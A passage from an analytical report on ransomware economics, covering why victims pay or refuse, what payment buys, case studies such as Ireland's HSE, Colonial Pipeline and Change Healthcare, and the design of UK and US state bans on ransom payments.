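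The regression may also understate insurance's effect on payment. It controls for whether victims negotiated, but insurance probably leads to payment partly through negotiation. Insurers push victims to hire response firms, victims who had one were far more likely to negotiate, and those who negotiated were far more likely to pay. The study does show that insurance weakens a victim's bargaining position. Other things being equal, insured victims got discounts about 22 per cent smaller, perhaps because gangs that know about a policy expect more money.

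The effect of outside advice is also hard to assess. Response firms led victims to negotiate and made a discount more likely, but had no clear effect on the size of the discount or on which of those negotiating paid. The advice has also changed since those cases. According to Coveware, lawyers who recommend paying to suppress stolen data are becoming rare, and starting from refusal is now standard practice.

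The study recorded whether attackers had stolen data, but not how damaging the data was, and found no clear effect of theft on payment. More recent cases suggest that sensitivity matters. Hinton reports that GuidePoint traced payments averaging about $600,000 per victim in 2026 to ShinyHunters, a gang that steals data without encrypting it. GuidePoint confirmed no payments from a campaign in which another gang, Clop, named about 71 victims. Clop had taken mostly engineering files, which create less regulatory pressure than customers' personal details. Law firms' confidential client records are much more sensitive, and they helped a gang called Silent Ransom win payments large enough to push Coveware's average payment to $1.88 million in the second quarter of 2026, when the median was $150,000.

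Evidence conflicts on whether larger victims are more likely to pay. In the Dutch records, victims with higher revenue were more likely to negotiate. They also appeared more likely to pay, but that result was not statistically significant. Coveware reports that large companies increasingly refuse to pay, particularly when attackers have stolen data but not encrypted it. The findings may differ because they cover different periods and kinds of attack.

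Longer outages should make payment more likely, but the Dutch regressions do not include outage length. Coveware says payment size tracks downtime and failed backups much more closely than it tracks company size. Sophos's sector figures also fit this idea. Among victims with encrypted data, 72 per cent of state and local governments paid, compared with 32 per cent of retailers, and Sophos points to the pressure on public bodies to restore services quickly. The survey did not test that explanation against others, such as weaker backups in local government.

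### How bargaining relates to payment

Victims in the Dutch study paid high opening demands more often than low fixed ones. This is the pricing paradox in the study's title, and selection causes it. Gangs running cheap, automated attacks demand a small sum from many victims and don't bargain. A gang that opens with a high demand has usually chosen a victim worth the effort of bargaining, and the victims who keep negotiating are those with the most reason to pay. Raising a demand would not by itself make a given victim more willing to pay.

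The kidnapping model predicted that a gang that refused to bargain could extract nearly the whole of W. Meurs and colleagues also analysed 237 negotiation transcripts from around the world, and these suggest the opposite. LockBit's discounts averaged under 8 per cent, and about 7 per cent of its victims paid. Akira, Conti and REvil gave average discounts of 22 to 41 per cent, and about a third of their victims paid. The study suggests that LockBit may have hurt itself by being so rigid. But the transcripts come from chats that gangs had published, and gangs may prefer to publish those of victims who refused to pay.

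In the same transcripts, nobody paid after ten messages or fewer, while about 45 per cent paid after more than fifty. Talking may not be the cause, since a victim who has decided to pay has more to discuss. In the Dutch cases, payment became less likely the more days the talks lasted. Both patterns make sense if victims who intend to pay send many messages within a few days, while others use the talks to delay.

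### What payment buys after an encryption attack

Gangs usually supply a working key to victims who pay. Among the 119 Dutch victims who paid, three (2.5 per cent) got no key at all. Another eight (6.7 per cent) got keys that arrived late, did not work at first or restored only some of their files. At least nine (7.6 per cent) faced a further demand. Even if no victim appears twice, these problems affected one payer in six. Meurs and colleagues warn that the figures for problems with keys are probably too low, because victims did not always report what happened after they paid.

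These failures are too rare to weaken gangs' bargaining power much. If 2.5 per cent of payers never recover their files, the gang's best demand in the earlier example falls only from $333,000 to $325,000.

An unlucky victim can still lose heavily. One company with no backups paid €10,000. The gang then said the price was per server and asked for about €1.3 million more. The company refused, and recovery cost it €2.5–3.5 million. Another victim paid €22,000 and received one of three keys. It got the other two without paying more by telling the gang how much withholding them would hurt the gang's reputation.

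Payment does not guarantee a quick return to normal either. A service company agreed to pay €300,000 after two hours of negotiation, waited two more days for a working key and was down for nine days in all. Victims can also recover without paying. In Sophos' survey, only 2 per cent of victims with encrypted data recovered none of it. Two-thirds had used backups, and the figures imply that at least one in seven both used backups and paid.

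Some victims also worry that paying will mark them as an easy target. None of the Dutch victims who paid after a first attack was attacked again within a year. With 119 payers in the whole sample, the risk could still be a few per cent, and higher if repeat victims did not go back to the police. The risk is unlikely to be as large as the ten percentage points assumed in the earlier example of a marked victim.

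### What payment buys after data theft

A promise to delete stolen data is a much worse purchase. In February 2024, police found data that the LockBit gang had promised victims it would destroy. According to Coveware, many lawyers and response firms had recommended paying because LockBit had a strong financial reason to keep its word and seldom seemed to publish a payer's data. These advisers judged the promise by whether the data appeared in public, the only outcome they could see. Paying may have prevented publication, as the victims wanted, but the data still existed and someone else could find, steal or sell it.

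In June 2026 a new group called Icarus broke into Klue, a software company, and took millions of records belonging to its customers, including business contacts, sales messages and prices. Someone reportedly paid a ransom to have the data deleted. It then emerged that a separate criminal group had kept the customers' names and samples of their data, which left the customers open to further extortion. Even if Icarus meant its promise, that promise did not cover copies held by others. The customers may also have had little control over the bargain they depended on.

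Payment does not reliably buy secrecy either, because victims can be exposed even if the gang keeps its promise. In the third quarter of 2026, someone leaked Silent Ransom's internal chats, which identified several victims who had paid to keep the attacks on them secret.

None of these cases gives a failure rate. In the Dutch records, which end in early 2023, no renegotiation involved a repeat demand over data that a gang had failed to delete. Coveware, which sees many cases, says that gangs frequently keep, resell or reuse stolen data after payment, but it gives no figure. A victim deciding whether to pay therefore has a rough estimate of the risk in paying for a decryption key, but almost no estimate of the risk in paying for deletion.

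### Why fewer victims pay

Payment rates may have fallen because victims have stopped believing gangs' assurances. The best test is a series of five campaigns by Clop, because the gang and its method stayed the same. Each time, Clop exploited a flaw in widely used software and stole data from many organisations at once. It encrypted nothing, so better backups cannot explain any change in payment rates.

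Coveware estimates that about 25 per cent of more than 100 victims paid in the first campaign, in 2021. In March 2023, nearly 20 per cent of 100 to 150 victims paid. A few months later, about 2.5 per cent of 2,000 to 3,000 victims paid. Coveware recorded no payments in the 2024 campaign, which affected several hundred organisations. The 2025 campaign was among the least successful.

LockBit's exposure cannot have caused the steepest part of this fall, since the rate had already dropped to 2.5 per cent in 2023. Much of that drop came from the size of Clop's campaign. A rate of 2.5 per cent implies 50 to 75 payers, up from 20 to 30 in the previous campaign. Clop probably reached many organisations with little to lose, some affected only indirectly, so the rate fell even though more victims paid.

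The later campaigns are harder to explain this way. Coveware attributes part of the 2024 result to the low sensitivity of the data. In 2025, however, Clop had stolen sensitive business data, and most victims could not work out what it had taken. Those conditions would once have led many victims to pay, but few even replied.

Distrust is a plausible reason for refusing to pay, but victims would have another reason even if Clop were honest. A victim who pays to suppress stolen data must usually still notify regulators and the people affected, and may still face lawsuits. As victims came to understand this, deletion became worth less to them. We can't separate the two reasons using the Clop campaigns, because both would lead victims to refuse.

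Better recovery is the stronger explanation for why fewer encryption victims pay, since gangs usually supply a key. In the third quarter of 2025, attackers had encrypted data in nearly nine in ten of Coveware's cases. If the remaining cases were all data theft alone, about 23 per cent of encryption victims paid in that quarter and 18 per cent in the next, while the rate for data theft alone rose from 19 to 25 per cent. The fall in the overall payment rate between the two quarters was therefore entirely due to encryption victims, although a change over a single quarter may be noise.

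Coveware credits better backups, but it belongs to Veeam, which sells backup software, so its view needs independent support. Sophos's survey provides only a little. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of encryption victims who used backups rose from 54 to 66 per cent, while the share who paid barely moved, from 49 to 48. The survey records whether victims used backups, which doesn't show whether the backups were enough to avoid paying.

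Police action has probably worked mainly by reducing victims' trust in attackers. A takedown can destroy the reputation that made paying a gang seem safe, even though it does not restore anyone's files. In the third quarter of 2025 one gang, Akira, accounted for 34 per cent of Coveware's cases. A year later no gang had more than 6 per cent, and attackers working alone accounted for as many cases as the largest gang. A victim has little reason to trust an attacker with no reputation to protect. If this is right, police action and failed assurances are partly the same explanation, though nobody has measured how much either contributed.

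Attacks have not so far declined as fewer victims pay. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point counted a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026. Gangs may be exaggerating some of the increase, but attacks have also become cheaper to carry out. The average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to figures that Darkweb IQ, a crime-prevention firm, gave Chainalysis.

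Gangs' income has held up too. Chainalysis initially traced $820 million in payments for 2025, 8 per cent less than its current figure for 2024. According to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, Chainalysis expects the total to reach about $900 million as it identifies more payments, which would erase the fall. In Coveware's cases from the third quarter of 2025, 23 per cent of victims paid, and the average payment was $377,000, so gangs took about $87,000 per case. A year later about a fifth of victims paid, but the average payment was $1.03 million, so gangs took roughly $200,000 per case. A few large payments can swing these averages, so the two quarters do not establish a trend, but they do show that p can fall while p × D, the average takings per attack, rises.

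## What hospitals, a pipeline and city governments did

For a handful of ransomware attacks, official reviews, audits and testimony to the US Congress show much about how long recovery took, what it cost and who else suffered. A board can't learn these things from a payment rate. The same records show who decided whether to pay and how little that person knew at the time.

### Ireland refuses and gets the key anyway

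On 14 May 2021 a gang called Conti locked the computers of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health system, and demanded about $20 million. HHS, the US health department, calls it the largest known attack on a health service's computers. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the attack affected more than 80 per cent of the HSE's IT, and 31 of its 54 acute hospitals cancelled services, including surgery and radiotherapy.

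The HSE and the Irish government confirmed the same day that they would not pay, according to PwC's independent review, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE*. They could not have known how serious the consequences of refusing might be. PwC found that the attack did far more damage, and for far longer, than the HSE first expected.

Conti then gave the HSE a working key for free, according to the law firm BLG (2022). The technology blog post *Insides on Ireland's health service executive ransomware case in May 2021* (BornCity) links this decision to public outcry. A gang usually loses nothing by leaving files locked, but withholding a key from a national health service during a pandemic may have been risky. Interpol was already helping the HSE, and deaths would have brought more police attention. Once the government had ruled out paying, Conti had little to gain by taking that risk.

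The gang gave up only half of its threat. It still had patients' data, and SC Media reports that it leaked some online to press the HSE to pay. The HSE and the government continued to refuse.

Other hospitals cannot count on getting a free decryption key. LockBit also gave one to a children's hospital, but a gang that did this for every hospital that refused to pay would soon earn nothing from hospitals.

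PwC's reviewers thought that without the free key, the HSE would probably have lost a significant amount of data and taken considerably longer to recover. Even with it, the HSE had restored only half of its network by just after the middle of June. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), a chapter by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, puts the whole recovery at 130 days, compared with an average of 70.

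Ireland's case is therefore better evidence of how much paying a ransom helps than of how much harm refusing does. The HSE soon had a working key, which is what a paying victim gets, and still needed more than four months to recover. Paying $20 million on the first day could have saved it only the short wait for the key. We don't know how long recovery would have taken if Conti had kept the key.

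The financial cost is uncertain, but BornCity gives an estimate of about €530 million for restoring the HSE's systems. A figure that large probably includes overdue work, since the hospitals still had tens of thousands of computers running Windows 7, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2020. The HSE also had no single person in charge of cybersecurity and no documented plan for recovering from an attack on that scale.

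### Change Healthcare pays and still has to rebuild

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, handles claims and payments between American doctors, pharmacies and insurers. Andrew Witty, then UnitedHealth's chief executive, gave a Senate committee the company's account of the attack in *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024). On 12 February 2024, criminals used compromised credentials to enter a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. They copied data, and on 21 February they locked Change's systems. The company immediately cut Change's data centres off from everything else, which stopped the malware spreading but was itself extremely disruptive.

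Witty decided to pay, and said his overriding priority was to protect people's health information. CBS News reports that he confirmed a payment of $22 million in bitcoin. The payment mainly bought the gang's assurance about stolen data.

Hackers posted some patients' records on the dark web anyway, according to lawmakers at the hearing. Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk* reports that Witty could not rule out that the attackers had kept copies to distribute. The company then faced a second demand. This Week Health's *UnitedHealth CEO* notes that Witty was also asked whether the company had paid more than one ransom.

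The payment does not seem to have helped the recovery much either. The attackers had locked Change's backups too, and Witty described engineers replacing thousands of laptops and rebuilding the data-centre network from scratch. His written testimony does not mention a decryption key. Nearly all pharmacies could process claims again by 7 March, about two weeks after the attack, but Change's payment processing was still at 86 per cent of its earlier level on 1 May, ten weeks after the attack.

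The ransom was a small part of the cost. Gregory (2024), writing for IBM, reports that the company had lost $872 million by that spring and expected the total to exceed $1 billion. It also faced 24 lawsuits.

Many of the people who suffered most had no say in the decision. In an American Medical Association survey that Gregory cites, four in five clinicians had lost revenue, and 55 per cent of practice owners had used their own money to pay bills and staff. UnitedHealth advanced doctors and hospitals more than $6.5 billion in early payments and interest-free loans. They would have received most of that money anyway or would have to repay it, but the sum gives an idea of how much cash the attack had held up.

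### UNM Health denies paying

EMS1's *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances* (2026) reports that UNM Health, a hospital system in New Mexico, sent ambulances elsewhere for two hours on 26 October 2026 after a cyberattack. UNM Health denies paying a ransom. A group called Byod claims to have reached 36,000 systems and patient data. Hospital officials say the attack affected only end-user devices, not core servers.

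If the officials are right, UNM Health had little to lose from refusing a demand for a key. But if Byod does have patient data, the worst harm may still be to come, and the short ambulance diversion doesn't show how severe it could be. The FBI was still examining the evidence when EMS1 published its report.

### How many patients die

The case for paying a ransom looks strongest in hospitals, where delays can kill. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) provides the best evidence of how often they do. The three health economists built a database of ransomware attacks on American health care between 2016 and 2021. An earlier working paper of the same title (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) counts 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals. The team matched these attacks with claims to Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65.

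The main test covers only patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. A hospital under attack turns people away, so those it admits may be sicker or healthier than usual, which could distort a comparison with patients treated before the attack.

The economists compared those patients with others whose stays began and ended in the five weeks before the attack. These two groups would differ even without an attack, because anyone in hospital on a given day is more likely to be on a long stay, and so to be seriously ill. To remove that difference, the economists measured the same gap at hospitals that had not been attacked by then and subtracted it. One comparison group was similar hospitals in the same state but a different hospital market, and the other was hospitals attacked at least five weeks later.

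An attack raised the chance of dying in hospital by 1.27 percentage points from a base of 3.74 per cent with the first comparison group, and by 1.40 points from a base of 3.64 per cent with the second. These are relative increases of 34 and 38 per cent, or about one extra death for every 70 to 80 Medicare patients in hospital when the attack starts. The estimates are imprecise. The standard error Neprash and colleagues report for the first implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points.

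Several checks support the result. Hospitals' death rates and patient numbers did not predict when criminals would attack, so the timing looks close to random. Leaving out the two largest attacks reduces the estimates only slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26 points, although the first is then significant only at the 10 per cent level. Deaths did not measurably increase at neighbouring hospitals, even though they took in most of the patients the attacked hospitals turned away.

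Two results in the working paper are reasons for more caution. First, its initial comparison gave an increase of only 0.77 points (p = 0.07). The published version compares attacked hospitals with a more closely matched group, which may explain the difference. Second, there was no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Perhaps some patients who died in hospital would otherwise have died soon after going home. The broader measure may also be too noisy to show an effect of this size.

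The working paper's estimates rise to between 1.28 and 1.87 points for the worst attacks, the 31 of 74 in which news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care. For Black patients, the increase across all the attacks was about 2.2 points.

Few patients are in any one hospital when an attack begins, so the total number of deaths is smaller than you might expect from the percentages. Paubox, which sells secure email to health care providers, cites the team's earlier estimate of 42 to 67 Medicare deaths over the six years. That is less than one death per attack on average, although the count excludes everyone without traditional Medicare.

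These estimates compare attacked hospitals with others, so they measure the effect of an attack. Measuring the effect of refusing to pay would require comparing hospitals that refused with hospitals that paid. Patients already in hospital when an attack begins are in danger from the first hour. Buying a decryption key usually takes at least a day, and using it takes longer, so paying can prevent only the deaths that would happen later in the outage. The number of patients at attacked hospitals fell by 17 to 24 per cent in the first week and recovered within about three weeks. Paying can save lives only by shortening that period, and nobody has measured how much it does.

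Some of the harm may also come from the security measures that hospitals adopt after an attack. Krebs on Security (2019) describes a Vanderbilt University study of more than 3,000 hospitals, about a tenth of which had suffered a data breach. Deaths among heart patients rose in the months and years after a breach, and the researchers blamed the hospitals' new security measures. The data included breaches as minor as a misplaced laptop, so the finding may not apply to ransomware. If it does, hospitals that pay the ransom will not escape this harm, since they have to improve their security too.

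### Colonial Pipeline pays before it knows the damage

Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021), by the company's chief executive, describes the first hours of the attack. An employee found a ransom note just before 5 a.m. on Friday, 7 May 2021. The gang, DarkSide, had locked the company's office systems. Staff feared that the malware would spread to the systems that control the pipeline, so they began shutting the pipeline down at about 5:55. By 6:10 all 5,500 miles had stopped.

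Blount decided to negotiate that evening and paid $4.4 million the next day. He told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (*Senate Hearing 117-429*) that he did not know at the time how much of the network DarkSide had reached. Colonial turned out to have good backups, but checking them took days. Government Technology reports that he feared that if Colonial refused to pay and the backups were corrupted, it would have to rebuild its systems, which could keep the pipeline shut for a week.

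He was therefore buying insurance against unusable backups. Suppose he thought there was a one-in-five chance that the backups were unusable, and that the key would then avoid a week's shutdown. Paying $4.4 million would be worthwhile if that shutdown cost more than $22 million. The pipeline carries about 100 million gallons a day, so $22 million is only about three cents for each gallon delayed over the week. On those assumptions the insurance was cheap, at least if we ignore the harm to DarkSide's later victims.

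But the key was of little use. Fortune (2021) reported within days that it was so slow that Colonial kept using its own backups. Other reports wrongly claimed that it did not work at all. SC Media reported that an executive from Mandiant, the security firm running the recovery, told a House hearing that the key worked, perhaps with some bugs, but that restoring from backups was quicker. Blount called the keys helpful but "not perfect".

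Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman asked why Colonial had paid at all if it could restore from backups. Blount answered that he had no way of knowing this in the first hours. That is a reasonable defence of the decision to pay, but a weaker defence of Colonial's preparation. A company that had recently practised a full restoration would have known much better whether its backups worked and how quickly it could restore from them. Colonial could also have kept DarkSide talking while Mandiant checked the backups. Colonial was not unusual in paying despite having backups, as the law firm BakerHostetler found that 20 per cent of its clients who restored from backups in 2020 had also paid a ransom.

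The company had run cyberattack drills, but its response plan had no guidance on ransoms. Blount consulted lawyers, negotiators and Mandiant before making the decision himself. He did not ask the FBI about paying, but he knew it discouraged payment.

Fuel began to flow again on the evening of Wednesday, 12 May, but a month after the attack Colonial was only just bringing seven finance systems back. In the meantime drivers had panicked, and Blount described people filling garbage bags with gasoline and fighting in line at the pumps. He said that on the first day he worried most about ambulances and other emergency services.

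The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency* explains how Colonial got some of its money back. Bitcoin transfers appear on a public ledger, so investigators could follow the ransom from one address to the next. They traced 63.7 of the roughly 75 bitcoins to an address for which the FBI had the private key, which works roughly like a password. A court then let them seize the coins.

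The seizure recovered 85 per cent of the coins but only about half of the ransom's original dollar value, because the price of bitcoin had fallen. In the kidnapping model, victims get the whole ransom back when police catch the gang, but even this unusually successful operation recovered much less.

Early reporting helped the Justice Department recover ransom payments. Colonial called the FBI on the first morning and told it about the gang's digital wallet two days later. *Justice Department Seizes and Forfeits Approximately $500,000 from North Korean Ransomware Actors* describes a smaller case in which the department recovered ransoms paid by health care providers in Kansas and Colorado, and also credited rapid reporting. Victims have good reason to call the police early whether or not they pay, but they can't count on getting their money back.

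### Atlanta and the price of defiance

The best-known figures on the cost of refusing come from city governments. In March 2018 criminals demanded about $51,000 from Atlanta. The city refused, and Dey and Lahiri report that it spent $17 million rebuilding its systems. Baltimore also refused and faced a bill much larger than the ransom. Two Florida cities paid instead, with Riviera Beach paying $600,000 and Lake City $500,000.

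Atlanta's defiance premium, the extra cost of refusing as a fraction of the ransom, seems to be enormous:

γ = ($17,000,000 − $51,000)/$51,000 ≈ 330

In the two-firm example from Dey and Lahiri's model, banning ransom payments helped only if the premium was below 0.56. If a premium of 330 were typical, no city should refuse to pay and no government should ban payments.

The comparison is unfair because it treats the whole $17 million as the cost of refusing. Rebuilding includes work that a city needs to do even if it pays, such as closing the hole that let the attackers in, replacing old machines and checking that nobody is still inside the network. The calculation in effect assumes that paying $51,000 would have put Atlanta back where it was before the attack.

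The defiance premium can include losses that defiance did not cause. Change Healthcare paid $22 million and had still lost $872 million by the spring of 2024. If it had refused to pay and lost the same amount, its defiance premium, calculated the same way, would have been about 39.

A fairer estimate would subtract whatever Atlanta would have spent after paying. Nobody knows that amount, but we can try different values:

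| Share of the $17 million needed even after paying | Extra cost of refusing | Defiance premium |
|---|---|---|
| None | $16.9 million | 332 |
| 90 per cent | $1.65 million | 32 |
| 99 per cent | $119,000 | 2.3 |
| 99.5 per cent | $34,000 | 0.7 |

Atlanta therefore probably lost money by refusing, provided the key would have worked and the gang would not have come back for more. But the size of the loss depends almost entirely on a number nobody has measured.

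The premium is also high because the gang asked for so little. In the kidnapping model, a gang that knows the victim would lose W by refusing, and has no chance of being caught, demands aW/(1 + a). That loss is (1 + a)/a times the ransom, so the premium is 1/a. If a is 0.5, the gang would have demanded about $5.7 million from a city with $17 million at stake, and the premium would have been 2. A premium of 330 would require an a of about 0.003, which would mean the city had almost no fear of provoking the gang.

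It is much more likely that the gang had not worked out how much Atlanta could lose, or that $17 million greatly overstates the loss. Either way, other cities should not expect such a low ransom demand. Lake City, which is far smaller, paid about ten times what Atlanta refused to pay.

### Help from outside, and two Ohio cities

Small governments rarely have the staff to handle an attack alone. In 2019 a Russia-based gang hit roughly two dozen Texas communities at once, and the state coordinated the response. PBS's *House oversight hearing on defending the U.S. electric grid against cyber threats* carries an Associated Press account, based on thousands of pages of records, of staff struggling for days without basic systems. A shared response team can make it easier to refuse to pay a ransom for towns that can't afford their own team, but it can do less for each town when all of them need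 help in the same week.

Other governments have refused since then, including Hamilton in Ontario in 2024, and St Paul and the state of Nevada in 2025. In August 2026, ransomware hit Lancaster, Ohio, a city of about 42,000 people. *Ransomware forces Lancaster, Ohio, to take city computers offline* (Topping, 2026) reconstructs the case from city records. Ransom notices appeared on employees' machines on 6 August, and the city took all its personal computers offline. The attack delayed card payments but did not directly affect emergency calls, water or telephones. Three weeks later, staff had recovered about 90 per cent of the city's data and programs, and they thought security concerns might prevent them from restoring some of the rest.

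Lancaster has not disclosed whether the attackers demanded money or whether it paid. Nearby Circleville announced the same month that it had restored its systems after an attack and paid nothing, but it did not say when the attack happened or which services it affected. A neighbouring city deciding its own policy could learn very little from either case.

### Patterns across the cases

Five of the attacks have usable accounts of the disruption, though Lancaster has not disclosed what it decided:

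| Victim | Decision | Recovery | Cost to the victim | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland's HSE, 2021 | HSE and government refused about $20 million on the first day | 130 days, with a free key | About €530 million, on a rough estimate | 31 of 54 acute hospitals cancelled services |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Chief executive paid $4.4 million on the second day | Five days for the pipeline, at least a month for finance systems | Colonial had not added it up a month later | Fuel shortages and panic buying |
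| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Chief executive paid $22 million | Two weeks for most pharmacies, over ten weeks for payments | $872 million by spring 2024 | Most clinicians surveyed lost revenue |
| Lancaster, Ohio, 2026 | Undisclosed | 90 per cent after three weeks | Undisclosed | Delayed card payments |
| UNM Health, 2026 | Denies paying | Two-hour ambulance diversion, full recovery time unknown | Unknown | Ambulances sent elsewhere |

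Ireland refused to pay and Colonial paid, but each decided within about a day, long before it knew what the attackers had damaged. An institution that plans to weigh the consequences during an attack will probably have to decide before it knows them. That is a strong argument for settling most of the policy in advance, including who has the authority to depart from it. It is also a reason to test backups, since Blount most needed to know what condition Colonial's were in and could not find out in time.

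The value of a decryption key depended on what other ways the victim had to recover. It mattered most in Ireland, where the HSE would probably have lost data without it. Colonial had good backups and barely needed its key. Change had lost its backups but rebuilt its systems anyway. Neither a key nor a payment brought any of the three a quick return to normal, and Colonial and Change, which both paid, still had a great deal of rebuilding to do.

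Most of the people who suffered were outside the institution that made the decision. A victim that considers only its own losses may be too willing to refuse, because it will underestimate the value of a quick recovery to patients and drivers, or too willing to pay, because it will ignore the harm that payment does to later victims. Blount said that he put the country's interests first, but he was thinking of people who needed fuel that week and not of the gang's next victims, who were also part of the country. Nobody at Colonial was in a position to weigh one group against the other, which is one reason to involve governments in decisions about critical services.

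These cases may not be representative, because most of them are famous for having gone badly. Congress holds hearings about an attack that causes fuel shortages, but has no reason to question a company that restored its files over a weekend. In McGlave and colleagues' database, news reports documented diverted ambulances or delayed care in only 42 per cent of the attacks on hospitals. A typical attack is therefore probably milder than those in Ireland or at Change, and refusing to pay probably does less damage.

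The sample also distorts the comparison between paying and refusing. Governments usually have to account for large recovery bills in public, so expensive refusals become well known. A private company that recovers quietly may never disclose the attack, whether it paid or refused. The victims who paid also differ from those who refused in size, backups and the kind of data they held, so we can't attribute differences in how they fared to the payment. Much of what we know about the two largest payments comes from the men who made them. Both were defending their decisions before Congress, and Witty had two dozen lawsuits pending at the time.

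## Writing a no-payment rule and judging whether it holds

An institution with a no-payment rule has decided in advance whether to pay a ransom, a decision Colonial's chief executive had to make in about a day. In April 2026 a British minister told Parliament that 52 per cent of businesses had a rule or policy against paying, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime and Cybersecurity* (2026). But a company's board can reverse its own policy, so some governments have turned to legislation.

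### The British plan

On 3 December 2026 the British government announced that it would ban public bodies and providers of critical national infrastructure from paying ransoms. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) gives hospitals, schools, councils, power stations and transport hubs as examples. *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (Zorz, 2026) cites a BBC report that the ban will also apply to data-theft extortion and that organisations breaking it will face penalties, including fines.

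Companies outside the ban may still pay, but many will have to tell the government about attacks. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that medium and large organisations must report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it, and again after 28 days. Organisations outside the ban that pay must also notify the government within 24 hours, according to CircleID's *UK Proposes Ransomware Payment Ban for Public Services and Critical Infrastructure*. The size test comes from the Companies Act 2006, under which a company currently counts as medium or large if it exceeds two of three limits: £15 million in turnover, £7.5 million in assets and 50 employees.

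The government had planned a stricter scheme, described in the Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025), in which victims outside the ban would have told officials before paying. Officials would have offered advice and could have blocked a payment to criminals under sanctions. The new plan has no such scheme, so officials will learn of a payment only after it is made.

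None of this is law yet. As of 5 December 2026, the government had not published its National Cyber Action Plan, which it promised for the following week. The government intends to legislate through the National Security Bill, but it has not yet decided how large the fines will be or exactly which infrastructure companies the ban will cover.

### Who must refuse

Two American states already have narrower versions of the ban that the Cabinet Office calls the first of its kind. The North Carolina General Assembly's *State entities and ransomware payments* (2021) covers all three branches of state government, the University of North Carolina, cities, counties, school districts and community colleges. Florida's 2022 law forbids state agencies, counties and municipalities from paying or otherwise complying with a ransom demand, but leaves out public universities and school districts. That gap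 is strange because gangs often attack schools. A gang that read state laws before choosing its victims would learn that schools in Florida can still pay.

National governments have mostly made promises about their own payments. In 2023 more than 40 members of the Counter Ransomware Initiative declared that institutions under their national governments' authority should not pay ransoms. The pledge is not binding and leaves local governments and private hospitals free to pay. Britain already had a stronger rule that bars government departments from paying, according to ITPro's *UK government officials consider banning ransomware payments*. The new plan would extend that rule to the rest of the public sector.

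US sanctions law forbids anyone under US jurisdiction to pay a gang that the Treasury has sanctioned, but it does not cover payments to other gangs. The Treasury can fine a victim who did not know who the gang was. Since victims often don't know, almost any payment carries some legal risk. Gangs can reduce that risk for their victims by hiding who they are. The Treasury sanctioned Evil Corp, a Russian group, in 2019. Mandiant reported in 2022 that hackers linked to it had switched to LockBit's ransomware, which made them harder to identify. Enforcement is also difficult. British law forbids payments to sanctioned gangs too, but Martin reports that the authorities did not open their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions until 2026.

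It is harder to decide whether a ban should cover suppliers. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests and other pathology services for hospitals in London. According to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience* (2025), the attack delayed more than 11,000 appointments and contributed to a patient's death. If a ban covers hospitals but not such suppliers, a gang can still stop a hospital's work and demand money from a company that is free to pay. Covering every supplier would include thousands of small firms that can't easily survive a long outage. In the Home Office's consultation, 62 per cent of respondents wanted to include suppliers and 27 per cent did not. A sensible compromise would cover only suppliers whose failure would stop an essential service within days.

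### Whether victims may talk to attackers

North Carolina bars public bodies from paying ransomware attackers or communicating with them. The ban on communication protects staff from pressure and from their own mistakes, such as revealing that they have no backups. It also removes the temptation to negotiate a price and then look for a way around the law.

But talking to the attackers can be useful even for a victim who will never pay. It can give the victim time to check backups, as Colonial could have done, and it may reveal what the gang has stolen. One victim in the Dutch records obtained two missing keys by arguing with its attackers. Read literally, North Carolina's wording would stop even state investigators from contacting a gang, though it would not stop the FBI.

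A rule that bans only payment is probably better than one that also bans negotiation. Schelling thought negotiators benefit greatly when the other side can see that they are unable to concede, and a victim who is allowed to negotiate can use that advantage. Institutions could still require staff to leave all contact with the attacker to police or a specialist.

The North Carolina statute also has a gap. It covers attackers who encrypt data and then offer to decrypt it for a ransom, but it seems not to cover a gang that only copies files and threatens to publish them. Britain's plan should cover both, and it does if the BBC's report is right. A promise to delete stolen files is the one victims have least reason to trust, so they lose less from a ban on paying for deletion than from a ban on paying for a decryption key.

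### Exceptions

A government that bans ransom payments without exception may have to watch people die when a payment could have helped. But if the ban has exceptions, gangs can work out from them how much harm they must do to get paid.

Pennsylvania's Senate approved a ban with an emergency exception in 2022, though the bill does not appear to have become law. Hunton, a law firm, described the exception as applying when the governor authorises a payment, while *Why The North Carolina Ransomware Law Won’t Help*, a blog post, described it as applying when the governor declares a state of emergency. Either version weakens the ban in the attacks where gangs can demand most. In the earlier example of a victim with $5 million at stake, a 6 per cent chance of payment was enough to make an attack profitable, so such attacks would still be profitable if a governor allowed payment in one out of ten.

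Ohio enacted a much wider exception in 2025. A local government there may pay only if its council, or equivalent body, passes a resolution or ordinance explaining why payment is in the community's interest. This is closer to a required procedure than a ban, but it may still prevent some payments, because the council has to act before the gang's deadline and members have to put their names to the decision. Lancaster, the Ohio city attacked in August 2026, could not have paid without such a vote.

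Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions, Security Minster Say* reports that Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised "national security exemptions". The Cabinet Office's December 2026 announcement contains none, so whether the ban will have exemptions is presumably still undecided. Among respondents to the consultation, 43 per cent favoured exceptions and 40 per cent opposed them.

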